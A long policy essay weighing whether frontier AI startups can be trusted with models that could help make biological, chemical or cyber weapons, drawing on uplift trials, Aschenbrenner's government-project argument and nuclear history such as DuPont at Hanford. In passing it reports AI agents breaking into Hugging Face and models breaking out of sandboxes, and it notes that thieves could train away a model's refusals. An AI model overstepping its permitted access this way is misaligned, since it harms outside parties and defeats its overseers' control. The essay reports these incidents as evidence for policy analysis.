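# Private AI Startups and Technology Relevant to Weapons of Mass Destruction

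## What WMD-relevant AI is and what fitness to hold it would mean

OpenAI and Anthropic, two San Francisco companies that grew as startups, are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. By the companies' own ratings, these models could now help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Both companies sell their models in competition with each other, Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers. Whether frontier developers with a startup's habits are fit to hold such technology, and what they would need to have in place first, depends partly on disputed facts about AI and partly on older questions about who should look after dangerous things.

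A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that can kill very many people. Some writers also include the most destructive cyberattacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as the two main opportunities AI gives terrorists. It also compares AI as a whole with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, since AI too has civilian uses and could cause mass destruction. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a nuclear bomb needs material that is scarce, hard to make and missing from the stock if stolen, while an AI model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

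An AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run and alter these "open-weight" models, and nobody can recall them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, which lets them safeguard the models with refusals, request filters, identity checks, and security around the weights.

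Developers can offer the same model weights with very different safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has the same weights as the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On one set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Anthropic's widely available Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, while Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model underneath, goes to organizations that Anthropic has vetted, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A thief who copied the weights would get the underlying ability without the filters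 or the vetting, and could try to train away any remaining refusals.

The last term, uplift, is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the tools they already have. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find in ten minutes gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

### What the companies say their models can do

The main abilities at issue are in biology and chemistry. Reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column privately asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, and almost all named a pathogen that spreads too widely and quickly to stop. Axios also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, so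 a severe enough computer worm might qualify without killing anyone.

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose top two levels are "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI decided to treat the launch of ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic had switched on its own stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, about two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, is still at High in both areas.

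Cyber capabilities have advanced further. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of an attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the later GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level in cyber. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, given only a general goal.

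This rating has some support from outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested a version without the public product's guardrails, and a simulated company network is easier to attack than a defended power grid. Still, the institute's experts underestimated how well models would do on their own test, which should worry people.

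Anthropic uses two thresholds in biology and chemistry. It describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as CB-1 and says that none has reached CB-2, though with less confidence than it once had. In June 2026 it called the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August it had also updated the novel-weapons threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 did too.

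To decide whether Mythos 5.2 required stricter safeguards, Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours with the model on hard research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because if Anthropic hasn't published a threshold beforehand, the decision rests on the judgement of people whose employer would owe stricter safeguards if they decided the other way. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

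Some outside testing in biology already happens. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in ability since earlier models, with no distinct jump. It also found that an early version, tested with the outer filters off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

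Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests run on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work the model can carry out on its own, but even that test uses a simulated laboratory. A weapon-maker has to work with real cells, which can die for no obvious reason.

### The laboratory trial and the doubters

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on the laboratory work that screen tests leave out. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, a list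 of goals and safety training, but no scientific instructions. The tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a benign virus as a stand-in. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA and produce virus particles. They also did a pipetting exercise beforehand and a measurement task alongside. The scorers didn't know which group had made each sample. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice without those filters.

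The preregistered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

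A null result from nine successes is weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but novices did far worse, which left the trial with about a 36% chance, by their calculation, of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62. They read the upper end as a probable ceiling, which seems right for the novices and models tested.

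But the models are old. The newest in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, and the ratings of late 2026 concern systems more than a year younger. The trial also addresses only half of the worry. It speaks to the CB-1 question, whether a beginner can make something known. It says very little about CB-2, where the user is already skilled and the AI fills in for a missing colleague, and Anthropic's own doubts have grown on that side. Hong and colleagues warn against taking their figures as a worst case. (One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the AI companies. It had a seat on the advisory board and no authority over the design.)

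Doubts about the threat rest on more than this one trial. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent their careers criticizing predictions of environmental doom and claim no expertise in AI, accept that criminals, states and other groups can do terrible damage with these tools, but they doubt that this will lead to catastrophe. They argue that many of the scenarios are speculative at best, and that new risks usually resemble old ones and have more accessible, less sweeping remedies than alarmed people suppose. AI companies also have a commercial interest in calling their products dangerous, because it implies that the products are powerful. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support bioweapons development. The company was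 heading for a stock market listing at the time, and "could support" covers a lot of ordinary microbiology.

If the doubters are right that AI provides almost no uplift towards a real weapon, most of the question about fitness goes away. These would be software companies with ordinary software problems, and nuclear-style secrecy, licensing and inspections would be expensive, slow down medical research and protect nobody. If uplift is real but modest, money might do more good at other chokepoints, such as the firms that make DNA to order. Even if there is almost no uplift, the cyber results still matter, because they don't depend on anyone's laboratory skill. And if the companies have been exaggerating, the public has had no good way to find out, which is itself a reason to want outsiders who can check.

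The evidence so far is inconclusive. A reasonable reading is that the mid-2025 models gave novices little help in a laboratory, that the same can't be assumed of current models, and that the companies' ratings are informed guesses by interested parties. This justifies examining the companies' fitness to hold the technology, but not treating a model like a warhead.

### What makes a company a startup

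A startup is a young company that raises outside money in order to grow fast. Founders tend to keep a large say in decisions, and investors tend to want growth more than steady income. Staff typically take much of their pay in shares, so their own savings also depend on growth. Startups tend to release products early and often, with few written procedures, and learn by seeing what breaks and fixing it. That approach is sensible for a photo app, but it is a poor way to find out whether a safeguard against pathogens works.

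Anthropic shows several of these traits. It released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It has a strong reason to keep up this pace, because more than 80% of its revenue in the quarter before its listing came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, which it must pay even if business is bad. It told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. OpenAI moves at a similar speed. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, which left outsiders 22 days to test it, report problems, and test the repaired version.

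The word "startup" fits awkwardly for a company as large as Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion at its offer price according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A listed company also loses some of a startup's traits, because it has to publish accounts and warn investors of risks. These duties have already led Anthropic to disclose that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, in an updated filing that Mowshowitz points to, made the day after the release of Mythos 5.2.

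Other traits carry over, and a few may get stronger. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and six co-founders still own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Staff still hold options and restricted shares, whose value now changes every trading day, and revenue still depends on the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI also still learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company rebuilt its research systems to cut models off from the live internet after its own AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

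There is evidence, however, that these companies care about more than growth. OpenAI says in the same document that it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional people to safety work. Six weeks is a significant delay because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose this delay itself and can end it whenever it likes.

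### Five tests of fitness

Age and market value settle little about whether a company should hold dangerous technology. Five questions get closer:

- Custody: can the company keep the technology from thieves and misusers?
- Competence: can it run hazardous work without serious accidents?
- Restraint: will it stop when stopping is costly?
- Accountability: who can overrule it?
- Verifiability: can outsiders check what it says about itself?

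Doing well on one of these doesn't make up for failing another. Pausing training for a year, even out of real caution, would do little good if someone had copied the company's weights the month before. Verifiability also limits how much credit a company can get for the other four. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure". He may well mean it, but he has a large personal stake in the company's growth, and an outsider who wants to rely on his promise of restraint needs to know who could hold him to it and how anyone would learn that he had broken it.

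## The argument that no startup can handle it, and the proposed government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks no promise from a chief executive could be good enough. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the US government will have to take charge of the most advanced AI. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people and well beyond the models now on sale. But he expected officials in Washington to become alarmed first by something close to today's worries, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself.

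His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology, comparable to a WMD.
2. A startup can't protect it from a hostile state's spies.
3. Commercial rivalry will make companies rush, including those that would rather be careful.
4. No chief executive or nonprofit board should command something so powerful.
5. Regulation is too slow to fix any of this.
6. So the government has to run the work, and a government project is the least bad option.

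Aschenbrenner relies most on the threat of espionage. He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop China from stealing a model's weights if China made that its top priority. Protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards around the data centers. Much of this can come only from the state. Once someone steals the weights, the company's own caution no longer matters, because the thief decides how carefully to use them.

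He argues that a company may want to use up some of its lead to solve a safety problem, but can't risk it unless its competitors slow down too. He also asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal, and thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. Boards don't reassure him, because he writes that the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

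He accepts that regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects something closer to a war. Someone would have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look doubtful, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights.

Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture that the labs and cloud providers join more or less voluntarily, so the government wouldn't have to buy the companies. Congress would fund the project, the Senate would confirm its leaders, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He observes in a footnote that private firms make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, which makes his plan unusually private by the standards of WMD. He wants the government to command the project,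 but shareholders might well keep their shares, although people often call the plan nationalization.

The argument has a gap, because most of its premises concern what startups do badly, while its conclusion also depends on the government doing better. He gives reasons to think the government would do better on security and command, but admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent on safety.

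### The forecast and how it stands

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone likes it or not, there will be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He separately judges that such a project would be the least bad option. The two claims are independent because a government could take over the labs and run them badly, or never start a project that would have been a good idea.

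In December 2026 the forecast is behind schedule, though its deadline hasn't passed. *How did Leopold do?*, a review of his predictions from March 2026, also found the government's response behind and investment in infrastructure ahead. (An AI model did the grading, so it shouldn't count for much.)

Frightening demonstrations of AI capabilities have come sooner than the government's response. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September OpenAI had rated a model Critical in cybersecurity. The government has mostly asked for access to models and offered to protect them. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June executive order rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day pathway for companies to show the government new models before release. A presidential memo that month directed agencies to guard frontier models and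 their data centers against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect AI technology. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche promising that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators."

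The closest thing to a government project is the Genesis Mission, which the official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls the nation's flagship program for AI in science. The program uses AI to speed up research but has not been assigned to build superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects. Anthropic alone has committed about 80 times as much to renting chips and servers.

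The Cairo Review says that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization" but that a softer kind is already under way, in which private labs begin to operate like regulated infrastructure. It expects the state to ask first for information, then for a say over some releases, then for classified work inside the companies, and to seize a company only in a crisis. Aschenbrenner's forecast of "some form" of government project would be hard to prove wrong if all of that counted, but he also predicted more specifically that the leading labs would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions, and the core researchers would move to a secure location. None of these three things had happened by early December 2026.

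He also has a financial stake in his view of AI, because he now runs a hedge fund that invests in it. Investors told Fortune (2025) that his essays and early bets showed unusual foresight. So far, his predictions about markets have been more accurate than those about the US government.

### Daalder's argument from nuclear weapons

In the summer of 2026, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, pointed out in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments don't let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons. Amodei has written that the most powerful AI may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material. Daalder concludes that states should control AI in the same way, and own it.

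This argument depends heavily on Amodei's comparison, and Amodei has a stake in the matter. Daalder thinks it significant that people who understand AI so often fear it, citing Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist who gave up his mathematics post to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere experts can still be wrong about how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

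Daalder's other examples, drugs and civilian nuclear technology, are regulated but allow private ownership. Drug companies have to run years of trials before selling a drug, and civilian nuclear technology operates under licensing and international inspection. Of his examples, only nuclear weapons belong exclusively to the state. A frontier model has millions of ordinary customers, so it looks more like a drug or a civilian reactor than a nuclear weapon.

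A reader replied to Daalder that nuclear control worked because there was a chokepoint, fissile material and the visible plants that make it, and that AI has none. The reply is right about copied models, which can exist without any such plant, but training a frontier model takes enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Gibbons (2026) goes further in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

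Daalder himself suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish. At Anthropic's listing price, that would cost several times the EU's annual budget, and it would not change who owns OpenAI, Google and the other AI companies.

Some people on the left also want the state to take over the companies, for reasons Aschenbrenner wouldn't share. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, the part of government Aschenbrenner wants in charge. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, complain that founders who feared unrestrained corporate AI gave in to market incentives themselves. All of them could support a takeover and still disagree completely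 about who should control the companies afterward.

### Carlsmith's objection to private risk

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who led research on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a more basic objection in November 2025, as he left for a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives the technology such companies are building a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's whole future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

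He mainly has in mind AI that escapes human control, but the principle also covers a person using AI to make a weapon. People who might die in an engineered pandemic haven't agreed to the risk, and most of them own no shares in the AI companies.

In a footnote to the same sentence, Carlsmith writes that ideally no single government or multilateral project would be in this position either, although he is less sure that this is feasible if anyone builds superintelligence at all. So his objection to companies doesn't by itself support a government project. Moving the weights from San Francisco to a federal site would give American voters some say over the risk, which is worth having, but people in other countries would face the same danger and still have no vote.

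Carlsmith would prefer a way to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks that it probably does more good than harm, and that others would carry on without it. One reader complained that the post read like a full justification for turning the job down. The post is odd but useful because Carlsmith writes in it that his new employer has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, which few people do when they start a job.

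### What a government project would cost

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the practical case against nationalization in 2026 in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his employer now has a stake in the answer. His first objection concerns staff. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier labs, and he doubts that a "Manhattan Project" for AI could employ them. The original Manhattan Project relied on émigrés such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Still, a project designed to keep secrets from China would have trouble clearing Chinese researchers, and those it turned away could take their knowledge elsewhere.

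Ball also doubts that taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centers would happily spend hundreds of billions of dollars, or trillions, on public ones. In a later essay, which Willison (2026) quotes, he explains why private investors wouldn't pay for them either. He says labs earn their return in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, and nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred government-approved companies. Anthropic's heavy dependence on its newest models supports his point about timing. The short earning period is also a problem for strict supervision, because every week of testing makes it shorter.

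Ball's broadest objection is about who gets the benefits. He accepts that a model like Anthropic's Mythos is both a weapon and a product, and he thinks America gains most if firms throughout the economy adopt such models quickly. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses will follow once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing's bombers led to the 707 airliner. But he doesn't say how anyone would know when it had, and drug research would have to wait in the meantime. The labs already sell the same weights with different safeguards to different customers, so they may be able to separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones without a state monopoly.

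A government project might also drive away foreign customers. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why anyone abroad would let a single US company or government control their relationship to the most powerful technology. This is as much a problem for Anthropic as for the Pentagon, but a government project would make foreign customers' dependence on the US government official.

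R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* adds that every big technological revolution brings calls for central control. That's true, but we can't infer much from it about a technology whose makers say it could help a novice produce a known biological weapon.

Ball himself called AI-assisted bioweapon research "a real threat model, obviously," in an interview with Wiblin, and worried about how powerful AI companies would be if they grew to be worth $50 trillion. He opposes drug-style licensing because he thinks the risks are too varied for one agency, and because both the industry and its enemies would lobby the agency. He prefers transparency rules, government testing for national-security risks, and private organizations that check the companies' claims. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of another interview, he favors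 oversight modelled on bank regulation, which covers the whole company rather than each product, and warns that state ownership could end in tyranny.

### One government in command

Aschenbrenner takes the worry about tyranny seriously, but replies that the US military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, and that courts, elections, laws and habits of restraint have kept it from doing so. Nobody proposes to check the government's nuclear weapons by giving arsenals to private companies. This is a persuasive defense of public control over existing weapons.

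The argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because AI could undermine the checks he relies on. One of those checks is that generals refuse illegal orders. Yet he says in his footnotes that a chief executive could mount a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president with the same AI would need fewer generals. If automation makes a rogue executive more dangerous, it also makes a rogue government more dangerous, so he can't assume that the old checks would still restrain the government.

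The Project would therefore need new checks from the start. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests requiring Senate confirmation for key officials. He also concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate, which is a serious gap in the proposal.

A separate company can act as a check on the government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had been running the lab, no outside company could have refused, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement. Aschenbrenner would dislike a company overruling an elected government on military matters, and that is a reasonable objection.

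A government project would also draw China's attention. The Cairo Review warns that the more Beijing sees American labs as part of a national-security project, the more pressure both governments will feel to tie their labs more closely to the state. The AI race would then be between two states, and less of the work would be public.

### The anthrax letters

The government has long handled deadly material, and not always well. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had acted alone.

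No court ever tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source of the spores but couldn't prove it by itself. Earlier the FBI had spent years investigating a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department later cleared and compensated.

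If the FBI was right about Ivins, government vetting didn't stop an employee from going rogue unnoticed, which is the danger Aschenbrenner sees at AI labs because, he says, they don't vet their employees. Ivins had a security clearance and about two decades of service at a military laboratory, and he even helped the FBI analyze material from the anthrax attacks. If the FBI was wrong, the government still doesn't know who took some of the most dangerous bacteria in the country.

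Anthrax also resembles model weights more closely than uranium does. Someone can take a trace from a flask and grow more, and the flask looks the same afterwards, so a laboratory has to monitor its staff as well as its stock.

The case shows that public ownership does not remove the risk from insiders, though a single case can't show that government laboratories are worse than private ones. In 2002 Congress required laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens to register and the people with access to pass background checks. The rules covered public and private laboratories, so government scientists also came under closer supervision.

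### Ownership or supervision

Under public ownership, the state would hold the weights, decide what to train and release, and pay for it. A company would do all of this under public supervision, but the state could inspect it, set conditions and order it to stop. Aschenbrenner's plan falls in between, with private shareholders and public command, though not all of his premises support that much state control.

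The threat from spies supports government help with security, and a legal duty on companies to accept it. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which Aschenbrenner himself cites as models, do secret work under private ownership. Strict security is expensive and unpleasant for researchers, so a company that adopted it alone might lose people to its rivals. A rule covering every frontier developer would solve that problem. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* also argues against The Project on the grounds that locking up the newest weights achieves less if capable models are cheap and widespread.

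Rivalry between the companies calls for a measure that binds them all at once. Within the United States, either a merger or a compulsory pause would do that. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios column, reports that on 30 November Amodei suggested a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, along with government power to block training or releases. A government project would still be in a race, but against China. Aschenbrenner says its leader's job would be "to build AGI, and to build it fast." An official who thinks a few months could decide a war has at least as much reason to skip a safety test as an executive who might lose customers.

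Aschenbrenner is right that ordinary rulemaking is too slow. An agency can easily take longer to draft a rule than Anthropic takes between models. But supervisors don't have to write a new rule for every model. Bank supervisors can examine a company continuously and order changes. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026 without owning any of the company, although The Cairo Review describes the process as improvised. Crash projects can also be slow. By Aschenbrenner's own account, Fermi waited months for $6,000 in the early days of the atomic program, and more months passed while officials ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable.

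His remaining argument concerns command, and it is his best one for going beyond supervision. If a model would let whoever controlled it overthrow a government, an inspector's order to stop might come too late or have no effect. The weak plans that expert teams produced with Mythos 5.2 suggest that today's models are a long way from that. For models at this level, the public needs somebody outside the company who can overrule its chief executive on training and release, and a supervisor with legal powers can do that.

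Giving the government a small stake in AI companies wouldn't help much. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman has floated having each leading developer give up 5% of its equity. A 5% shareholder can't vet staff or halt a training run, but it does profit when the company grows. The federal government already owns stakes in 41 companies. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. A former Federal Trade Commission official quoted in the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* sees government stakes in the AI supply chain as useful leverage for a president who wants to regulate the industry. But a law could give a regulator that leverage without giving the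 government a reason to want higher sales.

The companies now say they want binding supervision, which serves their interests because the alternative on offer is losing control of their businesses. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because startups can't afford the fixed costs that large companies can. His objection would matter less if the duties applied only to models above a high capability threshold, but open-weight models from smaller developers could then be exempt.

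In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, propose keeping development private while making the government responsible for judging the gravest threats. They don't think companies should evaluate themselves, but they admit that agencies may lack the expertise and equipment to do all the evaluation. So they want public institutions that can work inside and outside the companies, with enough access to the best models to decide whether and when to take extraordinary measures. Building this expertise before taking over a lab seems right, because a government without it would have to rely on the people already running the lab to explain the work.

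## Three private companies and nuclear bomb material

Daalder is right that the US government doesn't let companies own nuclear weapons, but it has let them make, process and trade the material inside them. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Raising the percentage takes large plants and a lot of skill, so someone who steals HEU skips the hardest part of making a bomb.

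DuPont made plutonium for the Army during the Second World War for a fee of one dollar. NUMEC, a Pennsylvania startup, held the government's highly enriched uranium under licence in the 1960s and couldn't account for a good deal of it. USEC, an enrichment company that the government sold to investors in 1998, managed the purchase of uranium from Russian warheads. The three companies worked on very different terms, which explain much of what happened.

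### DuPont at Hanford

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked DuPont to design, build and operate the plants that would make plutonium. The job covered three reactors, a fuel factory and two chemical plants at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont had made explosives since 1802 and built its own factories, but nobody had experience with large reactors. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the physicists' work and concluded that regular production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes the company as extremely reluctant.

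DuPont accepted that December. The government paid all of DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, and DuPont had to return any profit. The government owned the works, the plutonium and any patents from the project, and covered DuPont against any losses or liabilities. In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of the engineering, with the physicists in a supporting role. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* quotes Groves's recollection that President Roosevelt had initialled a letter accepting the unusual hazards on the government's behalf. Groves also recalled that government auditors disallowed part of the dollar because DuPont had collected it before the contract ran out.

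DuPont refused a profit mainly to protect its reputation. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its managers didn't want the company to be called that again.

These terms removed most of the commercial reasons a company has for taking chances. DuPont couldn't earn more by spending less on safety, because the government paid the bills. It also couldn't sell plutonium to anyone else, build a business on the patents, or gain customers by finishing before a rival. This may have affected the engineering considerably. The physicists' reactor design called for about 1,500 tubes of uranium, and DuPont's engineers insisted on about 500 more as a margin for error, which a company working for a fixed price would have had good reason to leave out. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, it soon shut down because fission was producing xenon, a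 gas that absorbs neutrons. With the extra tubes, the reactor had enough power to run anyway.

But the indemnity also removed a reason for DuPont to be careful. Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, particularly in its early years. Decades later, people who had lived downwind sued DuPont and the contractors that followed it, and the indemnity left taxpayers with the cost. The contract also didn't relieve the pressure to work quickly. DuPont was not racing competitors to market, but the Army wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

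In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. The Secretary of War pleaded with the company to stay, but it left the following year and General Electric took over. DuPont came back in 1950, when the government wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, on condition that it had full responsibility and that President Truman wrote a letter confirming the project's importance. DuPont told its 122,000 stockholders that it would again receive a dollar and hand over all patents, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. It ran the plant until 1989.

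DuPont could afford to give up the profit on plutonium because it made its money from nylon, paint and other chemicals. Its stockholders lost little. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable second business, and a contract with a one-dollar fee would take away most of their income.

### From government monopoly to private ownership

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave the government ownership of all the country's bomb material. Companies could work with the material, but nearly always as contractors in government plants, with the government paying their costs. OODA Loop, in a short summary of an opinion piece against copying this arrangement for AI, blames the AEC for putting weapons ahead of civilian power. That fairly describes the AEC's priorities in the early Cold War, but the claim in the same piece that electricity could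 otherwise have become almost free is much harder to believe.

To encourage a civilian nuclear industry, Congress in 1954 allowed private companies to build reactors and use nuclear material under licence. The government still owned the material and leased it to them, but a licensee in its own factory was much harder to supervise than a contractor in a government one.

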